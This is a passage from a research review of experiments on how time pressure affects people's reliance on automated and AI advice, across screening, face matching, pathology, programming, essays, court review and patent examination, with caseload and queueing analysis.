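Measuring the criterion over all bags at once can hide how strongly a screener responds to the aid. The screener in this example has a pooled criterion of −0.09, close to the 0 of somebody who ignores the aid, because the shifts after red and green signals nearly cancel out. Rieger and colleagues reported only pooled criteria, so we can't tell from those figures whether hurried people responded more strongly to the signals.

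The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, well above the hurried group's 1.96. If hurried people had followed the aid closely, their sensitivity should have been clearly higher with it than without it, but the experiment found no significant difference. However, the group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Advice before or after the person's own look

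Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice came before the image, and people did worse under time pressure with or without an aid. In the second, people inspected the image and then saw the advice before giving a final answer, and time pressure harmed only those who worked alone. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid. The person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

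Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid helps against time pressure only when its advice comes after the operator's first impression. This may be because late advice can correct a hurried impression without taking time away from looking. However, the conclusion rests on a comparison between two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people recruited online to judge whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but participants had no time limit for answering. Here too, they gave a first answer before seeing the advice, which came from a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the system was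 right 92.3% of the time.

| Time to view the faces | First answer right | Final answer right | Trials on which people changed their answer | Relative drop in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

The system helped most when people had two seconds. As in Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, it removed much of the deadline's harm. The gap between the two-second and ten-second conditions was 4.8 points for first answers and 2.2 points for final ones.

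Hua and colleagues interpret the more frequent changes of mind as greater reliance, but they also point out that hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers and so disagreed with the system more often. First answers were wrong about 15% more often with two seconds of viewing than with ten, and people changed their answers about 20% more often, so the extra mistakes account for most of the increase. Once people disagreed with the system, the shorter viewing time seems to have made little difference to whether they switched to its answer.

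Hua and colleagues had predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. The last column of the table shows a difference in that direction between the time limits, but it was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the system made only two errors in each time condition. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that proved too easy to match, produced no significant effects of the kind they had predicted.

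### Why people do worse than their aid

Final answers in the face matching experiment were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the system alone, although all participants knew how accurate it was. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this kind of shortfall with a 93% reliable aid, comparing people with statistical models of how well a person and an aid could do together. Hua and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people fell short of 100% accuracy even with help from a system that was never wrong.

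Part of the reason is that people are often sure of wrong answers. In the face matching data, participants were wrong on about a quarter of the answers they called definite, but they switched to the system's answer on only 7% of those trials. When they were guessing, they switched on about 30%. They also had trouble telling good advice from bad, switching on 16% of the trials where the system was right and 18% of those where it was wrong. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because the researchers had made the system fail on some of the most ambiguous pairs, and the photographs had gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants couldn't look again to check it.

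People can perform worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied people who watched for conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. People with an automated aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. In the face matching experiment, accuracy dropped similarly when the system was wrong, at all three time limits, so a generous deadline does not remove the problem.

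### How far the differences between the studies can be explained

Rice's group found that deadlines could improve performance with a good aid, but the Berlin group did not. The most obvious explanation for the difference is the aid's reliability. Rice and colleagues tested this directly and found that time pressure helped with a highly reliable aid and hurt with an unreliable one. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey suggest that their 85% aid was not good enough to be worth following. This explanation fits their ten-second group, which easily beat the aid, better than their five-second group, which did slightly worse than the aid. Reliability cannot fully explain the difference, because Rieger and Manzey also used a highly reliable aid and found no benefit from time pressure.

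Some evidence suggests that ease of checking matters too. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to find, and complying with the aid under time pressure was less beneficial when the target was easy to find. This makes sense, because a person who can spot the target at a glance gains little from following the aid. The Berlin participants were right 88% of the time without help, and Rieger and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for them to need the aid.

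How much the severity of the deadline matters is mostly a guess. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In their own five-second group, people who answered correctly took 3.2 seconds on average, so the limit often did not constrain them. Hua and colleagues compared three limits within one experiment and found that the benefit of the aid was significantly larger at two seconds than at ten. But they limited how long people could look, which is a different kind of pressure from a limit on how long people can take to answer.

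The order of the advice could explain why the aid sometimes cancels the harm of a deadline, but not why Rice's group saw an outright gain, since neither order produced one in Berlin. The order may not be decisive anyway. In a simulated medical X-ray search described by Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm of time pressure, and people with the aid searched less of the image when they were hurried. That is closer to the increased dependence Rice found, but people in the X-ray experiment still did worse than the aid alone.

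No meta-analysis appears to have pooled these experiments, and it would be difficult to do well because some measure reliance by agreement with the aid, some by changed answers and some by how little people search. The experiments suggest that deadlines usually make people's own judgement worse and often bring their answers closer to the aid's. It is much less certain that deadlines also make people accept more of the aid's errors, because few of these experiments included enough errors to test this.

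### Novices and artificial tasks

The participants in these studies were mostly students or other novices, so the results may not carry over to people who do such work for a living. Training can matter. Hua and colleagues note that specialist facial examiners reliably outperform novices, but they add that experience alone often does not help, and that professionals who check identity documents can miss a large share of fraudulent ones.

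Research with trained operators tends to study conditions other than time pressure. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied fatigue in 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor in sonar images. Over more than 24 hours without sleep, their accuracy with an aid that highlighted possible targets stayed about the same, but their trust in the aid fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Since they worked without the aid only once, while still alert, the experiment can't show how much worse tired operators would have done without it.

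Targets are more common in laboratory tasks than in real ones. Half of the Berlin bags contained a weapon, whereas a sonar operator may review an entire set of images that contains no threats. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that people give up searching sooner when targets are rare. If so, laboratory experiments may underestimate how early a hurried screener stops, although none of the deadline experiments described here combined time pressure with rare targets.

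The time limits in the experiments are artificial too. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), a study of the facial recognition system used in Italy, says that trained operators usually have no strict time limit and can check a match repeatedly. Passport officers have less time. Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, which is still many times longer than the experimental limits, though officers also have to do more in that time than compare two faces.

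The same time limit also puts some people under more pressure than others. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) distinguishes studies that give everyone the same limit from studies that base each person's limit on how fast they work without one. A five-second limit may barely affect a quick searcher but leave a slow one with half a bag unexamined. Individual limits would come closer to comparing the time available with the time each person needs.

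Finally, a time limit on each image is unlike the pressure in most offices, where people have a set number of cases to finish and can divide their time among them. Hua and colleagues propose testing an overall limit, such as ten minutes for a whole set of faces, and cite earlier research in which an overall limit did more harm than a limit on each item.

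## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

In many reviews, a person can check the AI's advice against a file or sample they still have. Researchers have used invented medical puzzles, tissue samples, essays and web applications to study how a deadline affects this kind of review.

### Logic puzzles with a clock on the screen

Swaroop and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Under one set, brain fog meant low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, a migraine, thirst and bloating needed tranquilizers. Participants needed no medical knowledge and could check any answer by working through the rules. One medicine was best, and another was acceptable but matched fewer symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and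 a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI scored 70% on average.

Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, some answered first and then saw it, some got a random mix, and a smaller group had no AI. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant adopted.

The experiment created time pressure with two on-screen clocks. One counted down the whole session and the other a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second clock turned red at zero and ran on into negative numbers, but there was no penalty for overrunning. Participants without clocks had sessions of the same length, so the clocks changed how hurried people felt, not how much time they had in total.

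In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle adopted 51% of the flawed recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time). But people who started without clocks worked faster in their second clock-free shift than in their first, after a shift with the clocks on. They seem to have kept a habit learned under pressure, as the New Mexico State University students did.

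Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute session either with or without the clocks. This time overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008).

| Second experiment | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
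|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Comparing p-values overstates the difference between the two experiments. When advice was shown with the puzzle, overreliance under the clocks was similar in both (56% and 59%). It differed more in the sessions without clocks (51% and 41%), as one would expect if those sessions weren't really relaxed in the first experiment.

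Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points, but hurried people with AI advice scored only three points lower than unhurried ones and still beat the AI's 70%. The advice was flawed on about 40% of puzzles, so people adopted about seven more flawed recommendations per hundred puzzles, and some of those still earned half a point. People without AI lost 15 points under time pressure, so the AI seems to have offset most of the harm to accuracy.

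The random-mix group was an exception, because its overreliance fell slightly under time pressure. Without time pressure, people in this group relied more on advice shown with the puzzle than people who got it with every puzzle, possibly because they saw it less often. That difference disappeared under time pressure.

Whether someone overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted whether they did so in the last ten. Under time pressure, the less reliant half of the participants scored better than both the AI and people without it, while the more reliant half did not score significantly better than the AI. This is partly true by definition, since adopting flawed answers lowers a person's score, but the pattern held when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who would overrely.

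### When the hurry comes and what causes it

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time participants had to look at a problem and give a first answer from the time they had to reach a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Most experiments combine these two periods. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. The second period had a clearer effect. Contrary to the usual expectation, people followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision.

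A likely reason is that these people already had an answer. Keeping it takes no time, whereas switching means reading the suggestion and weighing it. In terms of the drift diffusion model, their own answer had the head start. If that is right, rushed reviewers tend to stay with whichever answer came first, and time pressure makes them follow the machine more only when its answer is already on the screen, as it usually is in an office.

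Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025), in *Algorithm Reliance*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants did a low-stakes task, recommending jokes, at a pace that depended on how quickly customers arrived. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations.

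The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, an account of the same research, reports that there were roughly 400 participants and that they were averse to using the advice to make fast decisions. A worker can rely on an algorithm without getting through cases any faster, by studying each case at the usual pace and then adopting the recommendation.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Each person judged eight reviews with a 50-cent bonus for every correct answer, eight with an added penalty of 80 cents for every mistake, and eight where the bonus required a correct answer within 30 seconds. The AI was wrong on half the reviews in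 each set. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another saw the verdict with influential words highlighted, and the third saw the verdict with a short explanation from ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it against wrong advice. In the group with written explanations, the time limit significantly reduced both rates. The changes in the other groups were not significant. Following the AI more under pressure would not by itself explain the drop in both rates, because it should make people switch to correct advice more often.

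Haduong and Smith interpret these results as a sign that stress made people rely on the AI, and one participant reported just going with its decision on the timed reviews. But people also switched to correct advice less often, which doesn't fit that interpretation well. Hurried people seem instead to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The explanations could not have helped them much, because ChatGPT had written each one to support whatever label it was given.

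The experiment is a weak test for two other reasons. People are right only about 55% of the time on this set of reviews, so many answers were close to guesses. And because each set had four correct and four wrong verdicts, a person had only about two chances to switch to good advice and two to resist bad advice. The effect of the time limit on speed is easier to interpret. Participants took about 30 seconds per review with no limit but only about 20 with a 30-second limit, a drop of a third even though the limit roughly matched their normal pace.

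### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes one of the few experiments on time pressure and AI advice to involve professionals. The 28 participants were pathologists, trainees and laboratory staff, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually estimate it at a glance because counting takes too long.

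Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, so its mistakes were realistic. It was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

A researcher can't measure reliance on a percentage by counting agreements, because people often settle somewhere between their own figure and the machine's. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

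weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist's final estimate is 32%. The pathologist moved 12 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Averaging one's own estimate with an equally good adviser's gives a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only about 30% of the way.

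The measure can leave the range from 0 to 1. If the same pathologist ends at 50%, the weight is 1.5, and at 10% it is −0.5. The researchers therefore used an adjusted version:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

For a final estimate of 32%, this is 12 / (8 + 12), or 0.6 again. For 50%, it is 30 / (10 + 30), or 0.75. However, the adjusted measure ignores direction. A pathologist who moves away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, scores 0.25, the same as one who moves toward it, from 20% to 25%.

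Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Part of that rise may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, two weeks apart, and the adjusted measure counts any change as reliance. If hurried estimates vary more, the score goes up even when nobody pays more attention to the AI. A separate analysis modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the person's own estimate and the AI's. Its results were consistent with the main result: under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the person's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noisy first estimates could affect those weights too, so the rise in reliance is probable but not certain.

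To test whether people accepted bad advice, the researchers used the 25% tumour share that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They counted assessments in which someone's own estimate was on the correct side of that line but moved to the wrong side after they saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% each time. If the assessments were independent, these counts would be compatible with a true rise or fall of about four percentage points, more than half of the 7% rate, so they don't rule out a sizeable effect. The 7% is a share of all assessments rather than of the AI's mistakes, so it isn't comparable with the overreliance rates in the puzzle experiments.

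When the pathologists did accept bad advice, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin, because each average comes from 19 cases, individual errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

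Across all images, the AI improved the estimates. Working alone, participants were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seems to have increased their error less when they had the AI, but this difference was far from statistically significant.

### Programmers with one hour or four

Someone who builds a program with an AI tool does more than accept or reject a single answer. They may ask the tool for a plan, write part of the code themselves, paste in another part and spend an hour repairing it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose measuring reliance in such work by how much longer the work would have been without the tool.

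Their software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. A language model then picks out the steps that used AI and estimates what an average person would have done instead. If the real work took *n* steps and the imagined work without AI takes *m*, then

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, 15 of them with AI, and those 15 would have taken 95 steps by hand. Without AI, the whole job would have taken 85 + 95 = 180 steps. AI saved 80 of those steps, so the score is 80 / 180, or 0.44, even though the programmer used AI in only 15% of the steps.

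Forty experienced freelance developers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, half with a one-hour limit and half with four hours. The average offloading score was higher in the one-hour group (0.451 against 0.308, p = 0.018). The share of the final code that came from AI was also higher in that group (0.152 against 0.052), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072). Reported mental workload was almost identical in the two groups. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects a difference that these other measures miss.

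The effect also appeared in a simpler measure, the share of steps that used AI. It was 16.4% for developers with one hour and 9.7% for those with four (p = 0.03). Both groups took about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18 on average, but the four-hour group tended to take more steps by hand. This suggests that people with more time did more work themselves rather than using the tools less. The four-hour group also pasted in the AI's output unchanged less often (11.9% of interactions, against 25.6%) and rejected it more often (22.8%, against 15.6%).

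The study is partly circular as evidence about time pressure, because Padmakumar and colleagues treat it as established that time pressure increases reliance and use this to show that their score works. The earlier experiments they cite include those of Swaroop, Haduong and Smith, and Hua, which had more mixed results. The groups also rated their workload similarly, so it is somewhat unclear how pressed the one-hour group felt. Still, a meaningless score would be unlikely to separate the groups by chance, and people rated over 85% of a sample of the imagined steps as plausible.

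The score doesn't show whether the developers accepted bad code. Padmakumar and colleagues instead asked them ten questions about how their own program worked. Higher offloading scores were weakly correlated with poorer understanding (−0.145). The correlation reached −0.44 only after the researchers excluded 11 people who relied heavily on AI and understood their programs well. Five of those 11 said they had used the tool for features they did not know how to build, so heavy reliance may have been a way for them to learn.

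### Essays written with a chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a task closer to that of an official reviewing a case file. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle over polluted water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. People in a pilot study with no time limit took about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, some only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors.

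| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Zhi and colleagues report that having the chatbot from the start helps hurried people and harms unhurried ones, but the individual comparisons only partly support this. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly better than people who got it at the end, but not significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, no difference in essay scores was significant.

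The result on how people used the extra time is firmer. Twenty more minutes raised scores by 3.0 points among people without a chatbot, but by only 1.2 among those who had it throughout. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who had never had it. People given more time do not necessarily spend it on the evidence, at least when they can easily get a summary of it.

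In testing, the researchers found no case where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a good assistant, but it doesn't show whether hurried people notice when an assistant misrepresents a document.

### Law students checking debt claims

When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company that sued. Court staff are supposed to check the company's papers first. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for this check with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. It assesses whether a case meets each legal requirement, such as proof of the last payment date, and links each assessment to highlighted passages in the case file.

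In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then checked 12 cases each, half of the students with an AI assistant and half without. Each case had a ten-minute limit. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which favoured the company that was suing. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent about 26% less time on each one. The assistant helped most when students had to find one fact in many pages, such as the last payment date, which 88% got right with the assistant and 78% without it.

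Both groups had the same time limit, so the experiment measured the effect of the assistant, not the effect of the deadline. It does provide evidence on whether people can check an aid when they have a reasonable amount of time. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The linked passages let students check a claim in seconds, which may explain why they did better relative to their aid than luggage screeners and face matchers usually did.

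The court's own attorneys average about four minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Unaided students in the experiment rejected 73% of cases with defects that serious. The students had a detailed checklist as well as more time, so the gap can't be attributed to time alone. The 26% time saving also may not carry over to four-minute reviews. Worledge and colleagues point out that if everyone uses all the time allowed, the assistant saves no time, though it might then improve accuracy more.

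### How the results compare

The experiments that compared different time conditions measured two separate things, and only some of them measured both.

| Experiment | How far people followed or used the AI | How often they accepted its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, clocks on and off for the same people | – | 51% to 56%, not significant |
| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | – | 41% to 59%, significant |
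| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 0.48 to 0.54, significant | 7% of assessments in both conditions |
| Haduong and Smith, written explanations | Switched to correct advice less often, significant | Gave up right answers for wrong advice more often, significant |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 0.308 to 0.451, significant | Not measured |

*The two rows for Swaroop and colleagues cover advice shown along with the puzzle. Changes run from less time pressure to more.*

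The experiments used different scales, so their results are easier to compare if each change is divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the rise was about 0.15 standard deviations in the first puzzle experiment, 0.7 in the second, 0.5 among the pathologists and 0.8 among the developers. All but the first are moderate to large effects by the standards of psychology. These estimates are probably too high, because small experiments tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The estimate for the developers is the least reliable, as there were only 40 of them.

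Most of this evidence supports the claim that hurried people rely on AI more when its answer is available from the start. The evidence that they also accept more of its mistakes is weaker. The best support for this second claim is the second puzzle experiment, which had separate groups and many flawed recommendations. The main evidence against this second claim is the pathology result, which is based on 38 cases. Cao and colleagues' results limit both claims, because they suggest that people who have already committed to an answer may follow the AI less when hurried.

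### Experts, high stakes and newer AI tools

Of the professionals in these experiments, only the pathologists had their reliance on AI measured on their own kind of work, under two time conditions and with known AI errors. The researchers divided them into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. The most experienced pathologists therefore relied on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced, a difference three times the effect of the time limit. Experience was not randomly assigned, so another difference between older and younger pathologists could explain this. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts respond to advice much as online participants do, but add that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

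None of the experiments had high stakes. No patient's treatment depended on the tumour estimates, and the court had already decided the debt cases. Small sums of money were the nearest substitute, and they had mixed effects. Haduong and Smith's participants spent 40% longer on their first answer when a mistake cost them 80 cents, but were hardly more accurate. With money at stake, participants who were given written explanations also kept fewer of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. This might mean people who care about the outcome prefer to rely on themselves, but it doesn't show what they do when the stakes are high and time is short, as they are for an emergency doctor.

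The AI tools in these studies are also older or simpler than those now in use. The puzzle advice had a fixed error rate, and the hotel-review classifier was a basic statistical model. The essay chatbot and court assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Only the developers chose their own tools, mostly Claude and ChatGPT. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so following it in a hurry does less harm on average. The mistakes that remain may be harder to spot, but none of these experiments tested that.

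The research lacks an experiment that gives professionals a current language-model tool, varies how long they have for each case, and includes enough known errors to measure how many they catch. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. It could show whether staff come to rely on the assistant over months of use, but it would need to vary the time per case to show how a four-minute review affects their checking.

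## How caseloads set the time for each review

When the caseload sets the time for each review, a budget cut or a surge in applications can shorten every review without anyone deciding how long a review should take.

### The caseload constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on an office's reviews as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

The average time available for each review is the total reviewer time in a period divided by the number of cases that arrive. If one reviewer has 420 minutes in a day and 350 cases arrive, that leaves 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes eight minutes, the cases need 2,800 minutes of work, and the reviewer can check only 52 of them, or about 15%.

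The reviewer can check 52 cases properly and pass the other 298 unread, or glance at all 350. Suppose a full check catches 80% of wrong proposals. Checking 52 cases chosen at random then catches about 12% of all the wrong proposals, so glancing at everything is better if a 72-second look catches more than 12%. It probably does when most mistakes are visible on the first page, but probably not when finding any mistake takes several minutes of reading. An office that checks 52 cases knows that nobody read the other 298, whereas an office that glances at everything can report 350 completed reviews.

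Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. There is little doubt about the arithmetic, but the value of *L* is uncertain because an office first has to decide what counts as a proper check and then measure how long competent people take to do one.

Overload is also hard to see from inside the office, because staff learn only about the mistakes they catch. Suppose 14 of the 350 daily proposals (4%) are wrong and the reviewer catches half. The office records seven mistakes a day and misses seven. Then the caseload doubles, the time per case halves, and the reviewer catches only 25% of the mistakes. With 28 wrong proposals a day, the office still records seven mistakes but misses 21.

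### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

The constraint compares totals, but cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a lot, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = *L* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is *V* × *L* / *C*, the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. With an eight-minute review, the waits are as follows.

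| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 72 minutes |
| 95% | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 13 hours |

Waits grow so quickly as reviewers get busier because reviewers can't save idle time for when more cases arrive. A reviewer who is busy half the time can soon clear a backlog, but one who is busy 95% of the time has only three minutes in each hour to do it. At 100%, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

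A manager under pressure to cut a backlog can greatly shorten waits by accepting slightly worse checks. If a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time spends seven minutes on each case instead of eight, the average wait falls from two and a half hours to about 34 minutes. The manager can see the shorter queue the same day, but may never learn of the mistakes the reviewer would have caught in the eighth minute.

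Faster machines leave less time for each review when they produce more for people to review. Naito cites an analysis of over two million preprints, which found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background. Hiring reviewers raises *C* in steps, but the work can grow by a percentage each year. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. By the same formula, a tool that cut the time per case by 26%, as the court assistant did for the law students, would postpone overload by a little over a year.

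Growth of 30% a year doesn't continue forever. Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications and court filings. A hospital with a fixed group of patients doesn't get more scans to check because a program reads them faster. A benefits office is between these cases, because its number of applicants depends mostly on how many people need help, but a program that looks for suspicious claims can flag as many as its settings allow.

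### Patent examiners who lost time with every promotion

The best evidence on the effects of giving reviewers less time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The evidence involves no AI, but the examiners are in a similar position to the benefits clerk. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse is expected to grant the patent.

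The office allots each examiner hours per application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 had 45.1 hours and an examiner at grade 14 had 23.4. For simple tools, they had 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

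| Change from grade 7 to grade 14, in percentage points | Without a control for years of experience | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications granted | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections that were for obviousness | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | −5.1 | −2.0 |

The second row matters because rejecting an invention as obvious takes the most work. An examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. The third row is a rough measure of how hard examiners searched, since applicants supplied the rest of the citations.

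Frakes and Wasserman also looked at inventions whose owners had applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. US patents granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than those granted by grade 7 examiners. They estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner.

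This study compares the same examiner before and after a promotion. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so promoted examiners don't just get the easier ones. Promotions bring other changes besides shorter hours per application, but Frakes and Wasserman could check whether several of them explained the rise in grants. Pay also rises in steps within a grade, without any cut in hours, and grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises. Experience builds gradually, but the grant rate jumped at a promotion and later drifted down. Examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague only with the last two promotions, but the rise in grants began with the first.

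Informal supervision is harder to rule out, because supervisors may check a newly promoted examiner's work less closely. Frakes and Wasserman think this is unlikely to explain the results. Supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then tighten up again, and it isn't clear why examiners who were slacking would cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. Another limitation is that the study measures the hours examiners were allowed, not the hours they worked.

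*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later paper on drug patents, has evidence that doesn't depend on promotions. In 2010 the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application. Patents on secondary features of drugs, such as the dosage, then scored better on the paper's markers of validity, which were approval in Europe and how often the patents ended up in court. The change reached everyone at once, so something else that happened around 2010 may have contributed. The paper also found that promotions, which cut examiners' hours per application, made a difference for secondary features but not for active ingredients, which examiners can search for more easily. That is what one would expect if a cut in hours matters only when it leaves too little time for the work.

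Scholars disagree about whether more examination time is worth the money. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that it usually isn't, because so few patents matter commercially. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises a reply in which Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) called their conclusions about time "seemingly innocuous" but attacked the premise that the office grants many bad patents. That objection bears on whether the extra patents do harm, but it doesn't much affect the finding that examiners search less and grant more when they have fewer hours.

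### Job centres, welfare debts, borders and social media

The administrative cases that people usually cite are weaker evidence about time, because nobody varied the time and kept the rest the same.

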